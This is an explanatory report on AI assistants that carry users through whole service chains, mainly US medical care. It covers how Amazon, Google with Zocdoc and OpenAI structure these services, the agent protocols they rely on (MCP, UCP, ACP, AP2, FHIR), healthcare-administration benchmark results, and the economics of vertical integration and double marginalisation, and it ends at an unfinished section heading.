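# End-to-end AI service bundles and the concentration of control over daily life

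## What an end-to-end AI service bundle is

An end-to-end AI service bundle is an offer in which one AI assistant takes a person through every stage of meeting a need, from the first question to the last payment. An AI assistant is software built on a general AI model that a person instructs in ordinary language and that can act for them, for instance by making an appointment. Companies and regulators often call these assistants "agents". The stages of meeting a need, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or seeing a doctor, form a service chain. The company behind the assistant may own the businesses that do the work at each stage or arrange the work through partners.

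These bundles save people effort, but they also place one company between many users and the clinics, shops and other suppliers that serve them. The arrangement is a convenience as long as users and suppliers can bypass that company whenever they like; otherwise, the company can decide which suppliers get customers, on what terms, and what its users see. Health care is a useful place to study this difference because it involves a long chain of stages that separate organisations have traditionally run.

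### One medical visit in eight stages

An insured adult in the United States who has had a cough for three weeks first has to decide whether to see a doctor, and how soon. The patient chooses whom to ask, whether a relative, a nurse on an insurer's phone line, a search engine or an AI assistant. Next, the patient chooses a clinician and may use an insurer's directory, online reviews or a friend's advice. The third stage is an insurance check, because US insurers usually pay more towards clinicians in their network, meaning those with whom they have agreed prices. The insurer holds this information, and the patient or the clinic's front desk has to get it. The fourth stage is booking, which the clinic runs.

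The clinician runs the consultation and writes any prescription, though the patient can ask about alternatives. At the pharmacy stage, the patient again has a choice and normally picks the pharmacy where a pharmacist will check and dispense the medicine. In the eighth stage, payment and follow-up, the insurer pays its share, the patient pays the rest, and someone checks whether the cough has gone.

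Much of the effort lies between the stages. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) quotes an Amazon executive who said routine matters such as bookings and refills account for up to 60 percent of patients' calls to health systems. Amazon sells software to answer those calls, so the figure also helps it market that software. The article also cites a 2025 survey by the staffing firm AMN Healthcare, in which patients in US metropolitan areas waited an average of 23.5 days for a nonurgent physical with a family doctor, 16 percent longer than in 2009. Finding a doctor takes work too. *Zocdoc Launches Care Access Network to Make Providers Bookable* (Pennic, 2026) reports a survey by Zocdoc, an online marketplace for medical appointments, in which 69 percent of patients looking for a new doctor checked more than one channel.

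Each handover takes time and gives the patient a chance to turn to somebody else. An assistant that removes the handovers can also remove some of those chances. How many it removes depends on how the company behind it covers the chain.

### Three ways to cover the chain

Amazon owns most of the stages its assistant leads to. It bought One Medical, a primary care company, for $3.9 billion, and it runs Amazon Pharmacy. In January 2026 it launched its Health AI assistant inside the One Medical app. In March it opened the assistant to every US customer on its shopping site and app, without requiring a One Medical or Prime membership (The Next Web, *Amazon's Health AI is now open to all US customers*, 2026).

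The patient with the cough could describe it to Health AI at any hour. The assistant can take the patient's history into account because it reads diagnoses and medications through state health information exchanges, the networks US providers use to share records, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website*. According to Amazon, Health AI then suggests a virtual visit, an in-person appointment or urgent care and books it with a One Medical clinician, often for the same or the next day. When symptoms call for clinical judgment, it offers to connect the patient with a human by message, immediate video call or appointment. Amazon says the assistant can also help renew a medicine, which the patient "can choose to fill with Amazon Pharmacy".

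This chain partly removes the insurance check. Amazon charges $29 for a pay-per-visit message consultation and $49 for a video one, and neither requires nor accepts insurance for them, although Amazon Pharmacy takes most insurance plans. The message consultation includes 14 days of follow-up messages. According to Amazon, eligible members of Prime, its subscription programme, pay nothing for message visits about any of more than 30 common conditions if they come through Health AI. In weight-loss treatment, the stages work as one product. Pennic (2026), in *Amazon One Medical Expands On-Demand GLP-1 Care to 48 States*, described a service in which a patient pays $39 for a chat or $59 for a video visit about GLP-1 drugs, a class of medicines for diabetes and obesity, and can have Amazon Pharmacy deliver the prescription the same day.

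The first stage now seems to bring customers to the later ones. PYMNTS's *Amazon Fills the Prescription ChatGPT Can't* (2026) reported that Amazon's virtual care visits nearly tripled year over year in the first quarter and that most of them now start through Health AI. The number of Amazon Pharmacy customers rose by more than 60 percent in a year. These growth rates are given without starting totals and cover only Amazon, so its share of American health care may still be small.

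On 12 August 2026, Lowe (2026) announced in *Now you can connect even more of your favorite apps and services* that users of Gemini, Google's assistant, would be able to book doctor's appointments through a partner, Zocdoc. US users aged 18 and over describe what they need, browse clinicians' available times, and book a virtual or in-person visit without leaving the conversation (HLTH, *Zocdoc and Google Bring Real-Time Healthcare Appointment Booking to Gemini*, 2026). Zocdoc says the connection finds clinicians in the patient's insurance network, so it covers the third stage as well as the second and fourth. Previously, a patient who had learned from an assistant what kind of doctor to see had to search for one elsewhere.

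The clinician's practice pays for this through a one-time fee for each new patient Zocdoc brings it, including those who find it through Gemini. Joining Zocdoc is free, as are bookings by existing patients and by people who searched for that clinician by name. After the booking, the clinic takes over, and the patient deals with the prescription, the pharmacy and the bill as before.

OpenAI's Health in ChatGPT stops earlier still, at advice based on the patient's data. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) introduced the service to US users on 23 July. Users can connect Apple Health, records from supported US hospital systems, and One Medical or Function Health accounts. ChatGPT can then compare a new laboratory result with earlier ones, summarise what has changed since the last appointment and draft questions for the next. By default it asks permission each time before using the connected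 data, but users can turn this off. OpenAI describes the service as "supporting, not replacing" medical care, and its announcement mentions no booking, prescribing or pharmacy step.

The adviser has by far the largest reported audience of the three for health questions. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT such questions, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Early testers had over 70 percent of their health conversations outside the separate health space OpenAI had built, so the company let ChatGPT use the connected data in any conversation, including one about where to eat.

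| Stage | Amazon | Gemini with Zocdoc | Health in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom question | Health AI answers, using records | Gemini answers | ChatGPT answers, using connected data |
| Choice of clinician | Health AI suggests a type of care and leads to One Medical | Patient picks from Zocdoc's listings | Patient searches elsewhere |
| Insurance check | Pay-per-visit care takes no insurance | Zocdoc finds in-network clinicians | Patient asks the insurer or clinic |
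| Booking | Health AI books | Zocdoc books inside Gemini | Patient books |
| Consultation | Human One Medical clinician | Human clinician at the chosen practice | Human clinician; ChatGPT helps prepare |
| Prescription | Clinician prescribes; Health AI helps with renewals | Clinician prescribes | Clinician prescribes |
| Pharmacy | Amazon Pharmacy, if the patient chooses it | Patient's own pharmacy | Patient's own pharmacy |
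| Payment and follow-up | Amazon charges for the visit; clinician answers follow-up messages | Clinic bills and follows up | Clinic bills; ChatGPT tracks results over time |

All three products leave the consultation and any new prescription to a human clinician, but they differ in whose clinician it is. Someone who accepts each of Amazon's suggestions sees Amazon's doctor and uses Amazon's pharmacy, while someone using Gemini goes to an independent practice that has paid Zocdoc for the introduction.

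The categories also overlap more than the table shows. Zocdoc supplies bookings to Amazon's Health AI as well as to Gemini, so Amazon has a partnered chain in addition to the one it owns. Clinics can also use the Amazon telephone software that Kayser described, so a patient who avoids Health AI and phones an unrelated clinic may still speak to an Amazon system. Amazon has competitors, too. PYMNTS's *Amazon, CVS and Walmart Compete to Help Patients Pick Their Care* (2026) reported in late November that the pharmacy chain CVS was also giving patients ways to compare their options and that Walmart was helping them find outside providers.

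### The economic terms

Economists call a firm vertically integrated when it owns two or more successive stages of a service chain. Amazon owns the stages from the assistant through the consultation to the pharmacy. Google is not vertically integrated in this chain, but it is in another, where it makes AI chips, trains the Gemini models and distributes the assistant through its own Android phones and office software.

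Bundling means selling several products as a package. Tying means offering a product only to people who also take another, or offering it to them on better terms. Prime's free message visits are both bundled and tied, because they come with a shopping subscription and non-subscribers pay for the same visit. Amazon says patients may send a renewed prescription to another pharmacy, so its pharmacy option, as described, is not a tie. It would be one if Amazon renewed prescriptions only for customers of its own pharmacy, or charged other patients more for the renewal.

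Complements are products that are worth more together than apart. A booking tool is of little use without clinicians to book, as is a prescription without a pharmacy to fill it. Complements give firms a legitimate reason to combine stages, since customers benefit when the parts work well together. They also let a firm that is strong in one stage influence the next.

Market power is the ability to raise prices, or to worsen quality or terms, without losing so many customers that the change is unprofitable. Even a large firm has little market power if its customers would leave when it raised prices.

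A chokepoint is a stage that most users and suppliers must pass through, that they cannot easily bypass, and that rivals cannot easily replace. Whoever controls it has market power over both users and suppliers. One stage of a bundle can be a chokepoint while others are not, as when patients can choose among many pharmacies but have only one practical way to get an appointment.

### A test for a chokepoint

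Four conditions have to hold before a stage counts as a chokepoint:

1. Many users pass through it.
2. Suppliers cannot bypass it to reach those users.
3. Users cannot cheaply leave it.
4. Rivals cannot easily enter and offer the same thing.

Each condition is needed because the other three can hold without producing lasting control. An assistant with a billion users has little hold over a clinic whose patients are happy to telephone. A clinic that gets half its new patients from one assistant is in a weak position, but only while those patients keep using that assistant. If they can switch in an afternoon, the company behind it has to keep them content. Difficulty in leaving keeps existing users in place, but a good newcomer can still win over people who haven't chosen an assistant. A stage that has no rivals and is hard to leave matters little to society if hardly anyone uses it.

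The conditions can hold to different degrees at different stages and in different places. A city patient with five clinics nearby can ignore an assistant's suggestion more easily than a rural patient whose only quick option is a video visit.

The test also has to cover the services behind the assistant. Zocdoc's system connects to more than 175 kinds of medical record and practice software, and it supplies appointments to two competing assistants, the review site Yelp and insurers' own directories. If patients came to book mainly through such channels, most bookings could run through one intermediary even while several assistants competed. Zocdoc is not in that position today, because practices still take bookings by phone and on their own websites. But it already appeals to doctors' fear of being bypassed, telling them they must be "visible and bookable wherever patients turn first".

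### How concentrated assistants are, and how much trade they carry

The best public figures on how many people use AI assistants and how much trade passes through them come from *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an opinion on the AI agent market by France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence. It reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held over 84 percent of the sector worldwide in May 2026, a figure taken from press coverage of data from the market research firm Sensor Tower. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* gives the individual shares as 46.4 percent for ChatGPT, 27.7 percent for Gemini and 10.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude.

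Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) bases this share on unique users across mobile apps and the web, so somebody who asks one question a month counts as much as somebody who runs a household through the assistant. The market looks at least as concentrated when measured by time spent in assistant apps, but the leaders are different. ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek took nearly 90 percent of that time in the first quarter of 2026. Claude is not in that group, which probably has to do with its users preferring the web to the app.

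Neither number measures how hard it is for users to leave. ChatGPT's audience share fell below 50 percent for the first time in March 2026, which one would not expect if its customers could not leave. Many people also use more than one assistant. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI* reports that, in a January 2026 survey, 84 percent of US consumers who turned to AI for health information used ChatGPT and 49 percent used Gemini. (This 84 percent is unrelated to the market share.) These figures add up to 133 percent, so at least 33 percent of these people must have used both. The first condition of the test is therefore close to met for AI assistants as a group, and for ChatGPT among them, but the condition about leaving remains open.

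AI assistants have a large audience, but the Autorité found that less than 5 percent of the traffic to online shops in France comes directly from them. It added that the share could approach 25 percent in 2030, and its English summary, *AI agents*, gives a range of 20 to 25 percent. The projection is weakly supported. It is based on estimates by some of the roughly 40 companies and organisations that answered the Autorité's public consultation, and respondents that sell online or build assistants have their own reasons to expect a high or a low number. Even a 25 percent share would be smaller than that of ordinary search results in the first half of 2024, when search accounted for about 39 percent of traffic and direct visits for about 48 percent.

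Referral traffic is also an imperfect measure of assistants' influence. A shopper who asks an assistant which washing machine to buy and then types in the shop's address normally shows up as a direct visitor. If assistants begin to complete purchases themselves, a sale may not involve a visit to the shop's website, so referral traffic could fall even as dependence on assistants grows. In July 2026, no assistant in France could put a product in a merchant's basket or pay for it on its own, and users finished their purchases on the merchant's site. The Autorité noted that in the United States, firms such as American Express had begun to put in place the tools for a complete purchase.

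Several of the products that could change these figures are very new. Anthropic's Claude Cowork began working directly with files on users' computers in early 2026. Amazon brought Alexa+, the AI successor to its voice assistant, to France at the end of May, along with a shopping version. OpenAI added a personal finance service to ChatGPT in May and widely released its health service two months later. Google launched Zocdoc bookings in Gemini in August and planned to extend them to Gemini Spark, another of its assistants, within weeks, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini brings agentic healthcare booking to users with Zocdoc integration*. The same round of additions to Gemini covered restaurant tables, rental cars, event tickets and home repairs. Sensor Tower's May figures predate the Zocdoc connection and the wide release of Health in ChatGPT, so they describe an audience that mostly came to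 ask questions.

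## How an assistant completes a service chain

A patient sends an assistant a photograph of a rash and writes, "Get this rash seen this week." The assistant's language model produces only text, so the company that provides the assistant adds software that turns some of that text into actions. The software gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a fixed set of inputs. A clinician search, for instance, might take a specialty, a postcode and a range of dates. When the model writes a request in this format, known as a tool call, the software runs it and adds the result to what the model reads next. The model then writes another call or a reply to the patient. The loop continues until the patient has an appointment or something stops it.

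### One request, step by step

The model first drafts a plan from the patient's message, the photo, the company's standing instructions and the list of tools. It might plan to ask about fever and pain, check the insurance, find a clinician with a free slot by Sunday, and book. The model may misread "seen", which could mean a video call or an examination in person, or overlook a sign that the rash is urgent. It also can't use a service that is missing from the tool list, so if the only booking tool covers one company's clinics, every booking will be with that company.

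Next, the software looks up what it has stored about the patient. A model retains nothing between conversations by itself, so the company saves notes in a database and the software copies the relevant ones into the model's input, such as "free on weekday mornings" or "allergic to penicillin". Notes go out of date, and a child's allergy that a parent mentioned can be recorded as the parent's own. According to *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access* (Pennic, 2026), people who phone clinics that use Amazon's software can also resume an unfinished task in a later call without repeating themselves. Users lose more by leaving an assistant as it stores more about them.

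The assistant needs separate permission to read health records. The patient logs in to the hospital's system and approves access, and the system issues a token, a digital key that opens only certain data and that the patient can cancel later. The assistant sends the token with a query and receives diagnoses, medicines and test results. If the token has expired, the assistant gets an error message, which is easy to deal with. It is worse if the patient also has records at a second hospital that the assistant can't reach, because the record the model receives looks complete.

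The assistant can now search for a clinician by sending an outside service the specialty, location, insurance plan and dates. The service returns names and free slots. A calendar may be hours out of date, or the insurance data may be wrong. The model may also treat the list as complete and tell the patient that no clinician has an appointment this week, when the search covered only clinicians on that service.

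Before committing the patient to anything, the software should stop, show the clinician, time and price, and let the patient approve, reject or change them. People who get too many of these requests start approving them unread, but one broad approval leaves many choices open. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of a consumer who asks for a holiday under $3,000, which approves a budget but not every choice within it. A patient who asks for an appointment "this week" hasn't said whether they would accept a video visit, a clinician outside the insurer's network or a cancellation fee. The article describes a new open standard that records the terms an assistant accepted before a purchase and halts riskier choices until a person approves them.

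The assistant books by sending the chosen slot and the patient's details to the clinic, which returns a confirmation. The booking can fail if somebody else has taken the slot in the meantime. If the connection drops after the clinic has received the request and the assistant tries again, the patient can end up with two appointments. Programmers prevent such duplicates with an idempotency key, a unique label on each request that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat.

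If the visit must be paid for in advance, the assistant sends the approved amount and a code that stands in for the card number, and receives a receipt. The bank may decline the payment, or the final price may differ from the approved one. Finally, the assistant logs the calls it made, the answers it got and the approvals the patient gave. This log is of little help in a dispute if it has gaps or if only the assistant's company can read or alter it. PPC Land reported that Mastercard has developed a framework for this problem called Verifiable Intent, which creates what the company calls a tamper-proof log of actions the user authorised.

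### Published interfaces and direct operation

An assistant can reach an outside service in two ways. One is a published interface, usually called an API (application programming interface), which defines the requests the service accepts. Responses come in a fixed format, so "Thursday, 10:20, in network" arrives as three labelled facts. The service's owner issues the access keys and can withdraw them.

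The other way, which developers call computer use, is for the model to operate a website or program directly, as a person would. The software sends the model a screenshot, the model responds with a click or text to type, and the software carries this out and sends the next screenshot. By September 2026, OpenAI was advertising that its GPT-6 Astra model could fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar this way.

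Computer use lets an assistant operate a website without a programming interface or the owner's cooperation. It is slower than using a programming interface and more likely to fail, since a redesigned page or an unexpected pop-up can disrupt it. Owners keep some control over access because they can require login codes, add tests meant to tell humans from machines, or forbid assistants in the terms of use. Some disputes over this access have gone to court.

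### The Model Context Protocol

Without a common format, every assistant would need its own connection to every service. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a common format for connecting assistants to tools and data. It has three parts. The host is the application the patient uses, such as ChatGPT or Claude. It runs the model and controls which tools the model may use and when to ask the patient for approval. The server is a program that sits in front of an outside service, lists the available tools and runs them on request. The client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server.

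For the rash, a booking company could run a server with one tool that searches for appointment slots and another that books them. The client fetches the list of tools, the host shows it to the model, and the model calls the search tool. When the model calls the booking tool, the host can hold the call until the patient agrees.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is now the common way to attach tools to an assistant. In December 2025, the project reported 10,000 active servers, over 97 million monthly downloads of its development kits, and support in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Downloads include automatic ones by other software, so they are a poor measure of how many people use the tools. Finding a server was still a weakness in June 2026, when *well-known MCP Commerce Profile* (Soden and Walker, 2026) described a proposal under review in the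 project that would let a client read a description of a server at a standard web address before connecting.

### Protocols for buying and paying

Google launched the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026 with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) explains that linking 50 assistants or other places to shop with 50 retailers would take 2,500 separate connections. With a shared protocol, each of the 100 parties builds its side once.

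Under the Universal Commerce Protocol specification (2026), a business publishes a profile at a fixed address on its website. The profile lists what the business's system can do, such as checkout, discounts or delivery, and which payment methods it takes. The assistant sends the address of its own profile with every request. The business's system keeps the functions that appear in both profiles and picks the newest version of each that both sides support. It drops any extension whose parent function is missing, such as discounts when neither checkout nor cart remains. If no functions remain, the reply can include a link for continuing elsewhere.

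In Google's demonstration, an assistant requests a $35 bouquet from a flower shop. A 10 percent discount code takes off $3.50, and the shop's system returns a total of $31.50. The shop remains the merchant of record, the legal seller responsible for the order.

Google has since extended UCP to hotels and food delivery, and to three more countries. Rijo lists functions for searching a catalogue, filling a cart, paying and tracking an order, but none for medical appointments. An assistant could use UCP to buy a cream for the rash but would need something else to book the doctor.

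The specification had reached its August 2026 version by September, but Rijo puts adoption at only 26 sites. That count is probably narrow, because Shopify hosts a great many shops and, according to its developer documentation, each shop's business profile sits at the shop's own storefront address.

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe had published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) earlier, in September 2025, together with Instant Checkout, a way to buy products inside ChatGPT. A merchant adapts its checkout so that an assistant can start a purchase, and the assistant passes on a payment token without exposing the card details. As with UCP, the merchant stays the legal seller. It can also accept or refuse purchases from particular assistants.

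The two protocols differ most in how assistants and merchants find each other. A UCP merchant publishes its list of functions where any assistant can read it, without joining a central register. ACP had no equivalent in August 2026, although its developers were working on one. According to its website, adopting ACP does not automatically get a merchant's products listed, because each AI platform runs its own process for taking part. Merchants have to apply to take part in ChatGPT's.

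This contrast is smaller in practice. A published profile makes a shop readable to Gemini, but the lists are compared only when an assistant contacts the shop, and that comparison doesn't require Google to send shoppers there. Google also has its own conditions for checkout on its services. According to Rijo, Google's help page for merchants specifies a label for eligible products and requirements for payment providers.

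Neither protocol by itself establishes whether the shopper authorised the payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a checkout mandate, which secures what the assistant is buying, and a linked payment mandate for the money. Each has a matching receipt, and the mandates can serve as evidence if the buyer disputes the charge. AP2 runs inside a commerce protocol, and UCP has an extension for it.

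Version 0.2 also allows payments with no human present, under instructions the user authorised in advance, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for login and authentication standards. A patient could authorise any visit under $60 this week before knowing which clinician or time the assistant would choose. AP2 was still in early pilots in late July 2026, according to *AP2*, a documentation page by Lumar, a company that tests websites for use by AI agents.

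### Health records and appointment calendars

Health care has its own data standard, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which the standards organisation HL7 maintains. FHIR divides a record into units called resources, such as a patient, an allergy, a prescription or a laboratory result. Each type has set fields, so one company's software can read an allergy recorded in another company's software. An assistant with the patient's token can request a list of all current medicines instead of extracting it from a scanned letter.

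FHIR also has resources for appointments and free slots, but a standard format doesn't require a clinic to open its calendar to outsiders. Practices run many different scheduling programs, with their own rules on who may book what. The company behind an assistant could negotiate with the makers of these programs and with thousands of practices, or it could go through an intermediary.

Zocdoc, which connects to more than 175 record and practice systems, is such an intermediary. A practice needs only one connection to Zocdoc to appear in all the outlets it supplies. Pennic reports that changes in the clinic's schedule reach these outlets in real time and that bookings go straight into the clinic's system, so the front desk doesn't have to retype them. This solves the same many-to-many problem as UCP, but through a company rather than a public specification. A rival assistant can start building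 from UCP's public rules, but it needs a contract with Zocdoc to use Zocdoc's calendars.

Clinics can also choose the assistant themselves and limit what it can book. With Amazon's telephone software, a caller verifies their identity once against the clinic's record system and can then book a visit and ask for a refill in the same conversation. The software checks insurance during the call and follows the clinic's rules about which clinicians take which kinds of visit.

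### Referrals and prior authorisation

The chain is harder to complete if the clinician sends the patient to a dermatologist or prescribes a costly drug. Many US insurers pay for such care only after prior authorisation, an approval the clinic must request with medical evidence. A member of staff copies the evidence from the patient's record into a form on the insurer's website.

Computer use suits this work because many of the systems have no usable API. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026), published on 16 November, follows a patient's message through to an authorisation request for an MRI scan. OpenAI is working on authorisations, referrals and discharge planning with the insurer Cigna, with CVS Health, and with Abridge and Ambience, which make software for clinicians. Landi (2026), in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use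 agents*, calls the work a test, but healthcare organisations can already use the tools, set which steps need approval and keep audit logs. The same developer's models could therefore prepare a clinic's request and help the insurer process it.

*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) measured how often earlier models finished this kind of task. Its 135 tasks, designed with healthcare administrators, used imitations of a health record system, two insurer websites and a fax service. Each task had about 13 parts on average, and an assistant passed only if it got all of them right. GPT-5.4 had the best score on individual parts, at 82.8 percent, but the best score on whole tasks was only 36.3 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6.

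Small failure rates add up quickly over a chain. If 13 steps each succeeded 82.8 percent of the time, independently of one another, only about 9 percent of chains would finish. For nine chains in ten to finish, each step would have to succeed more than 99 percent of the time. The actual result was better than 9 percent, presumably because the failures were concentrated in the harder tasks. Many failures occurred in handling documents and moving data between systems. Bedi and colleagues also left out login codes, CAPTCHAs and session timeouts, which an assistant would meet on a real insurer's website.

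Better interfaces alone might not have helped much. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) gave models structured access through MCP to 20 simulated health care programs, along with a handbook of 1,290 documents. The best configuration completed 28.0 percent of the 75 tasks, and the rate fell to 3.8 percent when models had to do all the tasks in one session. Models struggled to apply dense medical and insurance rules and to complete handovers that were irreversible once submitted.

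Newer models have replaced all of these, and the low scores were not fixed. Bedi and colleagues raised an open model's success rate by 23 percentage points by training it on only 100 tasks. *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT for Healthcare* (Pennic, 2026) reports OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra on complex tasks in a clinician's inbox. Reviewers rated 99 percent of its actions clinically safe across 325 tasks, and physicians found the work very or extremely helpful in 93 percent of 646 assessments. In one example, the model read a child's fracture notes and weight, drafted ibuprofen dosing instructions, and left them unsent for a clinician to check. The 99 percent therefore measures the safety of work that a human still has to approve, while the two benchmarks measured how often a model completed an entire administrative job correctly.

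### Who governs the standards

The companies that started these protocols have handed some of them to industry bodies. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. OpenAI and the payments company Block also contributed projects to the new foundation. Anthropic said that MCP's governance would not change and that its maintainers would keep running it. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance to keep it "platform-agnostic", according to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments group. A second group, on how users delegate actions to assistants, started with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, according to the FIDO Alliance.

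Google, Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair were the founding members of UCP's Tech Council. The Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) project announced in April that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe had joined. All ten are technology, payment or retail companies. Anyone can write an extension under their own web domain, but only UCP's governing body can approve functions under the protocol's own name. ACP is open source and takes outside contributions, and any business or AI platform can implement it.

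Shared governance keeps a single company from changing the message format to suit itself. It also helps new assistants, which can use the connections merchants have already built. But a specification covers only how two systems exchange messages once they are in contact. The assistant's company still decides which merchants or clinics to contact, what they must do to qualify, and in what order to show them. A clinic could follow every open standard and still never appear in ChatGPT. The open licence would let the clinic build its own assistant but wouldn't bring it ChatGPT's users.

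Suppliers are equally free to refuse access. Amazon joined UCP's council eight months after it blocked the web crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, so a company can help write the rules for access while denying it to its rivals. Companies also decide how to rank results. The Stack reported that OpenAI promised results "ranked purely on relevance to the user" when it launched Instant Checkout, but OpenAI could drop that promise without changing ACP.

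The table lists the points where someone can refuse the request from the patient with a rash. Most refusals interrupt the chain, and the patient notices. But if someone removes a clinic from the ranking, the assistant books another clinic and the patient sees no interruption.

| Control point | Who holds it | What a refusal does to the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The assistant's company controls the user's account; the clinic or its record system confirms who the patient is | The assistant can't read records or book in the patient's name, so the patient has to log in or phone |
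| Memory | The assistant's company | The patient repeats preferences and history; the chain continues more slowly |
| Records | Hospitals, clinics and their software suppliers, with the patient's permission | The assistant relies on what the patient remembers and may miss an allergy or a medicine |
| Interface access | The clinic, shop or an intermediary such as Zocdoc on one side; the assistant's company on the other | The assistant operates the website directly, turns to another supplier or hands the task back to the patient |
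| Ranking | The assistant's company, or the marketplace that supplies its list | The chain finishes with a different supplier, and the patient may never learn of the one left out |
| Payment | The patient's bank, card networks, payment processors and the merchant | A purchase stops at checkout; a medical visit can often go ahead with a bill afterwards |
| Technical standard | MCP's maintainers, UCP's Tech Council, OpenAI and Stripe for ACP, the FIDO Alliance for AP2 | Existing chains keep working, but a new function needs a private extension or a separate connection |

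## What joining the stages saves

Joining the stages of a service chain can lower its total price and cut the time patients and staff spend between stages. Economists and competition authorities have focused mostly on the price saving, which goes back to an 1838 result and holds only under certain conditions. The time savings depend on fewer conditions, but researchers have measured them only in parts of the chain.

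### Why separate sellers can charge too much

The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot imagined one monopolist selling copper and another selling zinc to makers of brass, who need both metals in fixed amounts. He found that merging the two monopolists would benefit both them and their customers. Linnemer (2022), in *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization*, traces the idea to this example and notes that the engineer Charles Ellet reached the same result for canals and railways in 1839. Ellet calculated that dividing a line between two companies would raise the toll by a third.

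The same reasoning applies to a medical visit with five paid stages, such as advice, booking, consultation, medicine and delivery. Suppose that patients need all five, that each stage has only one seller, and that providing them costs nothing. At a total price of P, patients buy Q = 100 − P visits. A company that owned all five stages would earn P × (100 − P), which is highest at a price of 50, so it would sell 50 visits and make a profit of 2,500.

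Now suppose five separate companies own the stages and each charges 10. The total price is still 50, and each company earns 500. If one raises its price to 30, the total rises to 70 and sales drop to 30. That company now earns 900, but the other four earn only 300 each, and the combined profit falls to 2,100. The company doesn't bear the others' losses, and each of the others has the same incentive to raise its price.

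To find where this ends, let each company choose its own price p to maximise p × (100 − P), taking the other prices as given. Raising p by one unit brings in one more unit on each of the 100 − P visits sold, but loses one visit worth p. The company therefore stops when p = 100 − P. Adding this up over n sellers gives P = n × (100 − P), or

P = 100n/(n + 1).

Two sellers charge 66.7 in total, a third more than the single owner's 50, as Ellet found. Five sellers charge 83.3 in total and sell only 16.7 visits. Their combined profit is 1,389, compared with 2,500 for the single owner. Consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they do pay, equals Q²/2 here, so it falls from 1,250 with one owner to 139 with five sellers. Patients lose 1,111 in total, the same amount as the sellers, but it is a much larger share of their original benefit. Economists call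 this problem double marginalisation because each seller adds its own margin to the price.

The formula assumes that all sellers set their prices at the same time. In many supply chains they act in turn, and each adds a margin to the price it paid the previous seller. Economists usually cite a 1950 article by Joseph Spengler for this case, but Spengler treated it only informally. Linnemer worked out the price for any number of successive sellers. With the demand used here, the first seller adds 50, the second 25, the third 12.5 and so on, so the final price with n sellers is 100 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ). With five sellers, the final price would be 96.9 and they would sell about three visits.

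### When the price saving disappears

This saving requires market power at more than one stage. Where several pharmacies compete, the price of dispensing stays close to its cost, which is zero in the example, so there is no margin to remove. Only stages with market power count towards n in the formula.

| Who sells the five stages | Total price | Visits sold | Combined profit | Consumer surplus |
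|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate monopolists | 83.3 | 16.7 | 1,389 | 139 |
| Two separate monopolists; three competitive stages | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 | 556 |
| One monopolist; four competitive stages | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| One owner of all five stages, without rivals | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Five competitive stages | 0 | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |

If only one stage has market power, its seller already charges 50, and buying the other four stages would not lower the price. Patients do best when all five stages are competitive. A single owner without rivals removes four of the five margins but still charges the fifth.

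Sellers can also remove the extra margins by contract. Kwoka and Slade (2020), in *Second Thoughts on Double Marginalization*, describe a two-part tariff, in which the supplier sells at cost and collects a fixed fee. In the case of two monopolists, a clinic that got its medicines at cost would maximize its profit at a total price of 50 and earn 2,500. If it then paid the supplier a fixed 1,250, both would earn more than the 1,111 each made before. *Complementary Monopolies and Bargaining* reaches a similar result with a model in which monopolists offer supply schedules and then bargain with each buyer. But Kwoka and Slade cite a study of airlines whose agreements to sell tickets for each other's flights left some of the double margin in place. They argue that a merger should get credit only for savings beyond those a contract would achieve.

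The form of a fee therefore matters as much as who owns the clinic. Zocdoc's charge for each new patient raises the cost of taking on that patient, much as a supplier's margin would, though it doesn't apply to return visits. A flat monthly fee wouldn't change the cost of taking on one more patient.

The example also assumes that patients need every stage and pay the full price. Someone with a cough may ask a pharmacist for advice instead of paying for a consultation, which limits what the clinic can charge. An insured patient who pays a fixed amount per visit has little reason to care about the rest of the bill. The model better fits care that patients pay for themselves, such as Amazon's $49 video visits.

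Prices can even rise after a merger if the merged company also sells rival products. Kwoka and Slade give the example of Coca-Cola merging with a bottler that also bottles Dr Pepper. The merged company may raise the price of Dr Pepper to move customers to Coke, and if enough of them move, both drinks can become more expensive. Luco and Marshall found that when soft drink makers bought bottlers, the bottlers raised the prices of rival drinks, according to Beck and Scott Morton's *Evaluating the Evidence on Vertical Mergers* (2020). A company whose AI assistant takes bookings for both its own clinics and others could have a similar incentive.

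### Less searching, repeating and waiting

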